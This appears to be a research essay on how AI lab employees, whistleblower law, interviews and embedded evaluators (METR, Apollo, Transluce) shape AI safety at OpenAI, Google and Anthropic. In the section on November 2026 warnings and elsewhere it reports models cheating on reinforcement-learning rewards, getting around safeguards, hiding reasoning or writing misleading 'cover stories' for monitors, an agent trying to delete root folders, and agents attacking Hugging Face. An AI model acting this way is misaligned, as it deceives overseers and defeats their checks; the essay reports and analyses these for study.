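| Publishing | Customers, reporters and legislators can add pressure | Confidentiality agreements and the fear of a lawsuit |
| Organising | The company risks losing many people at once | Colleagues need a way to talk to each other and agree on a demand |

Outright refusals rarely become public. In 2018, according to Bloomberg, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it. The refusal worked because the engineers were influential and their managers needed them to build the feature.

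### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left the company in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, had resigned in May, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left that summer. Kokotajlo said those who left had not coordinated, and he thought people were "sort of individually giving up".

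After OpenAI dissolved the team, some of its members moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee that May and added Zico Kolter to its board in August. The resignations may have encouraged both steps, but OpenAI did not say so. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing the "most capable and safest AI systems".

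Employees left OpenAI one at a time, so the company never faced a joint demand that it could meet to keep them. Each departure also made things harder for those who stayed. Kokotajlo said that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives, so he was not surprised that labs concluded it would be good for humanity if they won the race. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AI's risks.

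The count is one former employee's estimate, and he could only guess at most of his colleagues' reasons. He thought he had probably done some good at OpenAI but regretted not leaving sooner.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Kokotajlo was free to speak because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within about a week the company told former employees that they could keep their shares, and it released most of them from the promise.

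The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to promise to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

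OpenAI gave way on the exit agreements much more readily than on anything its safety staff had wanted while they worked there. The concession was easy to make because giving up the clause required no computing power and delayed no product, while keeping it would have put off the researchers OpenAI was trying to hire.

### Google's military contracts

Google employees have staged two large protests against the company's work for the Pentagon, with opposite results. In 2018 Google was a partner in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, as Nolan recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

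In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse a new classified contract. Google signed the contract hours later, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. It lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for any lawful purpose. The contract includes language that they should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this language doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, and in June a Google director resigned over the company's military contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.

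Several things had changed since 2018. Google had removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had learned from that protest and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs had made employees more worried about their jobs. Google never announced the new contract to its staff, and one DeepMind researcher said many still didn't know about it. Competitors had accepted similar terms, and the government's treatment of Anthropic had shown that a company could suffer for refusing.

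OpenAI's staff had somewhat more success with their company's Pentagon deal. At least one senior employee resigned, others protested, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract did seem to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for some kinds of domestic surveillance, though the company had published only a small part of the text. It is impossible to tell how much the employees achieved and how much was due to the boycott, but they had public attention that Google's staff lacked.

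### One researcher's attempt to stop the deal

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop Google from signing. In his July 2026 essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that he concluded Google wouldn't care if 100 research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He thought he might need only one of those people, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

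Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition asking Dean to act. He helped persuade Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, and lined up several senior employees who said they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. He used his holidays to write a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms, which proposed a review body that could delay a contract by up to ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but Google would have to disclose this in a yearly report to its AI staff.

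Over lunch in March, Turner offered Dean the job of running the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner then sent the proposal straight to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Their team seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months, and Google signed before the end of April.

Still, the campaign may have had some effect. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report from March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of the 2018 protests and partly because its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic. The officials worried Google might back out again. So a protest can make a company less attractive to a customer years later, even after the company has dropped the promises it made at the time. Turner also acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

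It is unclear whether one star employee could have stopped the deal, because there is no public sign that Dean threatened to resign over it. Turner infers that he didn't, because the contract lacks binding limits. Dean left in August, in the same shake-up in which Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Turner welcomed this but said that no public information connected it to the Pentagon. A resignation after the signing could not have worked as a threat, since Dean no longer had anything to offer in exchange for better terms.

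The account comes from one disappointed participant, who chose not to say what Dean told him at lunch. But it includes specific dates and documents, and it shows how an internal argument can fail without anyone rejecting it. Senior managers assured Turner that Google would never sign such a deal, and the people who could evaluate his proposal stopped replying. Google has since begun moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concerns that the team will lose access and independence.

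### Google's lifetime ban on criticism

Two more DeepMind researchers resigned over military work in October 2026. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI safely in classified settings or to develop superintelligence safely later, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Sofia Liguori's objection to existing military contracts with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

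Liguori had tried arguing internally first. She asked to use a team meeting to discuss Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and she says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide". When she left, she spoke to reporters even though her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life.

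Her British colleagues checked their own contracts for the same clause, and some protested that it could stop people from warning about AI risks. Google said that new employees would no longer face such restrictions, but did not change existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). An executive then told staff in Britain that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company, as Breese reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026).

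That is a real gain, and it came within about three weeks of Liguori's resignation. But an executive's assurance is weaker than a new contract, because a later executive could change the policy. Google, like OpenAI in 2024, gave its critics more freedom to speak but did not make the changes they had called for.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Employees who can't rely on a company's promises have to rely on the law. How much the law helps depends on where they work and what they want to report.

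California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most specific American law. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or from using contracts to silence them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These employees can also report breaches of the law. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, a requirement close to one of the requests in the right-to-warn letter.

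These protections have two large gaps. First, they cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Second, they cover reports to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities, but not to newspapers. Neither Turner's complaint nor Liguori's would easily qualify for protection, since signing a lawful military contract does not breach SB 53.

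Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report that shareholders are being misled. This matters more at Anthropic now that it has gone public. An employee there who knew that the company had lied to investors about a model's dangers would have some protection, but one who thought it had honestly disclosed a reckless plan would not. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would also protect AI workers who report a substantial danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

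Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. They can go to the EU's AI Office, and in some circumstances to the public. British law cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a danger to health or safety, but it sets stricter conditions for telling a journalist than for telling an employer or regulator. A lifetime ban on criticism, like Google's, could therefore keep people quiet even if it is partly unenforceable, because few employees want to test it in court. Liguori said she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that the prospect of a lawsuit was different.

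### The warnings of November 2026

Anonymous interviews let employees avoid some of these risks. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which were difficult or impossible to contain in tests.

The sources gave technical reasons. Labs improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehavior, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

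Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was for companies to use future frontier models internally but not release them to the public. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic said that it might hold back, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that its responsibility began in training. Neither company disputed in its reply that the models were hard to control.

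"Many employees" gives no number, and two dozen sources could all come from the most worried part of two large workforces. Some may not work at either company. But they were describing systems that almost nobody else could examine. If labs kept their strongest models to themselves, customers and most outside researchers would never see those models misbehave, and the public would depend even more on employees willing to talk. It is too early to say whether these warnings changed either company's plans.

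### Developers outside the frontier labs

Most people who build AI products work for companies that use existing models, and their problems are more mundane. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) spent about an hour interviewing each of 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents, systems that use software tools and act with some independence. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product, then chose one that their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, consequences and the safeguards against it.

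The developers knew their agents could be dangerous. One had built an agent that IBM's cybersecurity team flagged for "trying to find and delete root folder", which could have wrecked the computer it ran on. But the developers prioritized risks to the product's success, such as mistakes that would drive users away, over wider harms such as job losses.

The obstacles were mostly the drawbacks of safeguards and unclear responsibility. Of the 35 developers, 22 said that safeguards added engineering work, 12 that they made the agent less useful, and nine that there wasn't enough time. Fifteen described risks in parts of the system that another team had built or that they considered someone else's job. One said "I'm the tech guy" and thought that regulatory concerns belonged to the organisation. Even developers who wanted to act often had no reliable way to do so, because many of the available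 safeguards were AI models that could fail in the same way as the agent. One admitted that his team's disclaimer was a "crappy solution".

All the developers interviewed worked for one company, IBM, and Lee and colleagues recruited people who already had experience dealing with these risks, so developers elsewhere may pay the risks even less attention. The three researchers who coded the transcripts also worked for IBM at the time, though they discussed the themes with colleagues who didn't.

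These developers needed time, working tools and a manager who would take responsibility, none of which a law against retaliation provides. They weren't silenced or overruled. Rules about the product can help more, because they can give a cautious employee an argument that the business will accept. Eleven developers said they gave a risk higher priority when ignoring it could bring legal or financial penalties.

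### Replaceable staff and scarce talent

*If Anyone Builds It* describes the argument that quitting changes nothing, which assumes that OpenAI would carry on without the researcher and that Google would carry on without OpenAI. It is fairly convincing that Google would carry on while several labs have similar models, but doubtful that OpenAI would carry on unaffected if the researcher's skills are rare.

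*Researchers United*, a Brookings essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that AI labs' researchers may be "the most powerful workforce in modern history". An AI technologist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but the investor thinks losing staff could still be fatal to a lab. He admits that executives control the budgets, that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that others with similar ideas replace those who resign.

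A rough calculation shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose that giving in to employees would cost a company C, and that refusing would cause it to lose staff worth L with probability p. A company that cares only about money gives in when

p × L > C.

Suppose C, the cost to the company of giving in, is $200 million. If replacing an ordinary engineer costs $2 million in recruitment and delay, losing 100 engineers would also cost $200 million. But if 100 threaten to quit and managers expect only a fifth of them to go, the expected loss is $40 million, and the company refuses. A star researcher may be worth far more than an ordinary engineer. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the technology of Character.ai, a chatbot startup, and brought back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, according to Fortune (2026). If a researcher were worth that much, a 7.4% chance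 of losing him would be enough to make Google give in. The payment overstates Shazeer's value because it also covered technology and other people, but Turner's decision to concentrate on one person still makes sense.

The formula also helps explain why Google gave in over Maven in 2018 but not in 2026. In 2018, C was roughly the value of one contract and some goodwill at the Pentagon. In 2026, it included the risk that the government would blacklist Google, as it had tried to do to Anthropic. So even if just as many employees were ready to leave in 2026, their threat could fail. C is very small for silence clauses, which is why companies drop them so quickly.

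Employees don't always use their bargaining power to make a company more cautious. The most effective threat by any lab's staff was the 2023 letter that helped to bring Altman back after directors who wanted more oversight had removed him. Before Shazeer first left Google, he is thought to have written an anonymous memo complaining that the company was too slow and too averse to risk. Researchers push a lab towards safety only if enough of the hard-to-replace ones care more about safety than about shipping the next model, and Sun's interviews suggest that many of them think the risk is worth taking.

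Employees' power may also be temporary. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said automation was already shrinking workforces across the industry and making internal protest harder. As AI does more of the work of building AI, a lab will lose less when a researcher walks out, and managers will have less reason to listen to the people who understand the dangers best.

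## What do interviews and fieldwork show that technical tests do not?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the motives of whoever builds superintelligence will hardly matter, because the builder will lose control of it. In *Aligned to whom?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the question of whose values such a system should have is moot for now, because nobody can put any particular goal into an AI. Hiscott (2025) explains in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that they expect people to lose control of any superhuman AI by default.

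If they are right, people worried about AI should study the systems to find out whether a model has aims of its own, whether it hides them and whether engineers can change them. Interviewing a researcher at Anthropic won't settle any of these questions.

But the argument covers only part of the risk. The chance of this kind of catastrophe is

P(someone builds the system) × P(they lose control of it, if they build it).

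Suppose the second probability is 95% for every builder. Better motives at one lab can't lower it, so the only way to reduce the risk is to lower the first probability, which depends on executives, investors and officials. Anyone who wants to halt development, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, needs to know who could order a halt and why they haven't. Both have speculated about this after talking to many people in the industry.

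People who put the second probability lower often think it depends on how careful the builder is. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last is largely a question about people. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, four of the 17 specialists stressed recklessness or lack of care by AI companies when describing how humanity might go extinct. One of the 17, Adam Gleave, was unsure whether even a fairly careful company could stop its AI from taking over. Neither tests nor interviews can yet show whether it could, but if care makes a difference, it matters which companies are careful.

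### What tests of a model leave out

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release, a practice OpenAI has supported since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests miss a lot. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, when a company uses a model itself without releasing it to the public. Others depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company monitors every use and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened too early in development for tests of the finished model to catch. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do more of its work inside labs, but the example is a good one.

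Tests can also be too easy. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the results. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed a little extra information from Anthropic to reach that judgment.

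Other facts concern the people and companies behind a model, so testing the model can't reveal them. No test of GPT-4 could have revealed that Microsoft used it in India before OpenAI's internal review. Tests also can't show why a manager went ahead after seeing a worrying result, or what a lab intends to build next.

Interviews can also show what the people building AI want, which technical tests cannot. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours about a walk with a very influential person in AI, who was much more interested in what AIs would be doing with each other in 1,000 years than in what happened to humans next year. She thinks such views are uncommon in the labs. She has also noticed that "doomer" has become an insult among venture capitalists and startup founders, though less so at the labs, and she worries that this discourages young people from working on safety. People say these things at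 parties, so an outsider would have trouble learning them from published documents.

### What earlier fieldworkers found

Social scientists have studied experts at work for decades, and some of their best findings concern things the experts did not think worth mentioning.

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years, beginning in the 1980s, in American laboratories that built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. The builders, who called themselves knowledge engineers, interviewed a specialist, often only one, and turned the answers into rules. Forsythe found that they treated knowledge as explicit and extractable from a person's head. They rarely watched the specialist at work, so they missed what people know but cannot state, and what they know only by working with others. Their papers described the finished rules, and a reader could not tell what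 was missing.

Forsythe noticed a similar gap in how they described their own jobs. When asked about their work, they talked about solving problems and writing programs. She saw them spend much of the day in meetings, answering messages, looking after students and raising money, but they did not count this as real work. She thought the two omissions were connected, since people who overlook the social part of their own work will probably overlook it in a doctor's. A test that checked the program against the specialist's stated rules would have missed the same things the program did.

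Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked in 1995 whether the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. The physics was largely public, but weapon designers they interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories, said that the physics and the computer programs were not enough to design a weapon. The programs were approximations, and designers spent years learning when to trust them by working with older colleagues and comparing predictions with test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a whole generation stopped designing and testing, much of the skill would disappear, and a later generation would have to reinvent it.

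Some historical evidence supports them. The Soviet Union had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but both countries needed years to build a bomb. The interviews suggest that an invention lasts only if people keep practising the skills involved, whereas technological determinists tend to assume that it is permanent. The interview finding applies only partly to AI, because a thief who copies a trained model can run it without knowing how to train one.

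Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) bears most directly on the question of safeguards. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known since 1981 that hot gas sometimes damaged the seals. The usual explanation was that managers under pressure to launch had knowingly broken safety rules. NASA's papers seemed to confirm this because they included a series of formal waivers for the seals.

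Vaughan first read the waivers the same way. Through interviews and a much longer study of the archive, she learned that a waiver was an ordinary procedure at NASA, with its own reviews and signatures. The engineers had followed the rules. Each time they found damage, they analysed it, decided that the seals still had a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When slightly worse damage appeared next, it looked normal too. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it was too cold to fly, but they could not prove it with the data they had, and their managers overruled them.

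Her explanation calls for a different remedy. Stricter enforcement helps when managers break rules, but when everyone follows the rules while the standard slips, an organisation needs outsiders who remember the original standard. A lab may set a danger threshold and later decide that its latest model hasn't really crossed it. Test scores alone can't show whether the lab is correcting a badly chosen threshold or letting its standard slip, as NASA did.

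### What 25 researchers expected of automated AI research

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people about AI systems that do AI research. Seven were researchers at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked in industry and two worked at nonprofits. They were asked what these systems would look like, what the labs would do with them and what governments should do.

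Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk arrive sooner. In 17, interviewees feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or regulate it. Six raised the concentration of power, because the first company or country to automate AI research might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

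The interviewees also agreed fairly widely about the path. Seventeen described AI that first speeds up a programmer, then handles parts of a project, and finally runs whole research projects alone. They disagreed about how hard the later steps would be. Researchers at the labs mostly saw a clear route through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would need new ideas and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Fifteen people from both groups distinguished carrying out an experiment from choosing which one is worth doing, and often thought the choice would be harder to automate.

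A poll could have detected that division, but the interviews help to explain it. Lab researchers said they regularly discussed self-improving AI and that their leaders encouraged it. One former lab researcher said that people inside had watched sceptical arguments fail every couple of years. A PhD student said that raising the subject in universities could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics also remembered decades of broken promises about AI. But labs attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate. The lab researchers therefore had better evidence than academics but also stronger incentives to be optimistic about their own technology, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to their views.

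The researchers also explained why labs might keep an AI researcher to themselves.

| Reason to keep the model internal | Transcripts | Reason to release it | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling it would help competitors | 12 | The lab needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| Computing power is worth more for the lab's own research | 10 | Governments would not let labs keep it to themselves | 7 |
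| Others could copy or misuse it | 6 | The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
| | | Customers know uses that the lab doesn't | 4 |
| | | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. If so, a lab would gain more from selling access to its model than from using the model for its own research only if it charged customers more than ten times the cost of the computing.

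Field and colleagues give two different counts of the researchers who expected labs to hold models back. In their summary, 17 of the 25 expected models with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. In the detailed results, 20 people gave a clear answer about models capable of AI research, of whom ten expected labs to keep them internal, four expected public release and six thought it would vary. The larger figure may include people who expected labs to sell some models and keep others, but Field and colleagues do not reconcile the two.

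Larger surveys are better for measuring how common a worry is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts estimated that, without new safeguards, dangerous AI capabilities had a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses), and competition between developers had a 16.6% chance. But the survey could measure only the risks on its list, and it grouped AI that develops other AI with several other abilities under "dangerous capabilities", so the ratings don't show how much that ability worried the experts. In an interview, a researcher can bring it up unprompted and explain why it worries them.

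### How those expectations compare with late 2026

The researchers were right that labs would use important models internally. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). By November employees were telling Axios that the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI were unsafe to release. But the labs have also kept selling very capable models, as the researchers who stressed the need for revenue expected. The six who refused to choose between "internal" and "public" therefore seem to have judged best.

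The interviewees predicted fairly well what the labs would do, but were less accurate about the labs' reasons and about what the American government would do. They talked mostly about competitors and computing power, whereas the employees who spoke in November 2026 worried that their companies could not control the models. The seven interviewees who expected governments to intervene thought officials would stop labs from keeping powerful models to themselves. In June 2026 the American government instead made Anthropic take two models off the market.

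Many interviewees also doubted that "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response, would work. A nonprofit researcher pointed out that the more precisely you define a red line, the less it has to do with the danger that worried you. A lab researcher thought that people might cross a threshold and find it "just like not that big of a deal". That reaction could be sensible if the rule was written too early, but it is also close to how the NASA engineers came to see damaged seals. Five of the 25 interviewees preferred transparency requirements, such as reports on how far a lab has automated its research.

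### Evaluators inside the labs

One nonprofit researcher told Field and colleagues that the most useful step would be to measure directly how much AI speeds up research at the frontier companies. A year later METR did so at Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

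Benchmark scores show roughly how fast Anthropic's models improved, but METR needed to know what had happened inside the company to estimate how much of the change was due to AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If both estimates are right, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life".

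Private documents also showed that a public statement by Anthropic, though not false, made the company seem further from its early warning threshold than it was. In August, Anthropic's public report described the acceleration of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

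The public still has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. Outsiders would want to confirm this division, since OpenAI's superalignment team received far less computing power than it was promised.

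In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about the company's systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and desks, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. Sam Altman had promised similar access at OpenAI in September, but the terms OpenAI agreed with its own evaluators in November are narrower, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show.

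| Evaluator and company | Staff or duration | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it | OpenAI can request redactions, and there are special rules for what employees say |
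| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing about internal-only models may appear |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The OpenAI terms are weakest where interviews would help most. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". If someone outside an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation,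 which might well deter an employee with something damaging to report. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours, but a true remark may never appear if OpenAI holds the only other evidence. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

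The restriction on Transluce may matter even more. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, the kind the public knows least about, but it can publish findings only about released models. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though each company provides free computing. The evaluators still depend on the labs for access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had turned down a job offer from the company. Anthropologists have long depended on access in a similar way, since the people they study can ask them to leave.

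### When measurements contradict what people believe

People who use a technology every day can be badly wrong about what it does for them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

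Interviews alone would have led to a confident but wrong finding, because the programmers were sincere and had just done the work. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is no guide to whether they save time now, but it is good evidence that people can't reliably judge their own speed.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence because it had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and because Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence,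 including METR's own tests of the model, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research.

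## How far can these accounts be trusted?

The programmers in METR's trial had no reason to mislead anyone, and they were still wrong about their own speed. Many people who describe life inside the AI labs have reasons to slant their accounts, because they own shares, run competing companies or lost an argument there. Others have signed agreements to keep quiet. Reporters and researchers also decide whom to ask and what to print. These problems distort accounts in different ways, so no single check will catch them all.

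### Who agrees to talk

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss automated AI research, and 25 (14%) took part. Twenty of the 25 (80%) named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. If the 25 were a random sample, a standard 95% margin of error would put the share among all such researchers between about 61% and 91%.

But the 25 chose to take part, and the margin of error ignores that. Suppose we assume nothing about the other 157. If none of them shares the worry, the figure for everyone invited is 20 out of 182, or 11%. If all of them share it, the figure is 177 out of 182, or 97%. In general, if a fraction p of the other 157 agree, the overall share is

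(20 + 157p) / 182

which reaches one half when p is about 45%. So anyone who says that most of the invited researchers hold this view is assuming that at least 45% of those who didn't take part hold it too. That may well be true, but the interviews can't show it.

Researchers who agreed to be interviewed probably differ from those who declined. One who thinks self-improving AI is a fantasy has little reason to spend an hour discussing it, while a worried one may want to warn people. The invited researchers weren't typical of the field either. Field's team found them partly by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and partly through contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The team did look for critics, but one PhD student they interviewed doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

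The questions may also have influenced the answers. Before asking about risks, the interviewer asked whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a year, and described it to anyone who didn't know it. People who have just heard that story may rate the danger higher.

Even the counts are uncertain. In the abstract, 17 people expect labs or governments to increasingly keep advanced models to themselves, but the chart shows only ten. Even if all five people without a clear answer were among the 17, at least two others must be in a different group on the chart, perhaps because the two counts used slightly different questions or different coders. Claude sorted people for the charts by reading one transcript at a time and choosing among four codes. It had to supply supporting quotations, which makes its mistakes easier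 to find, but Field and colleagues don't report comparing its choices with a person's.

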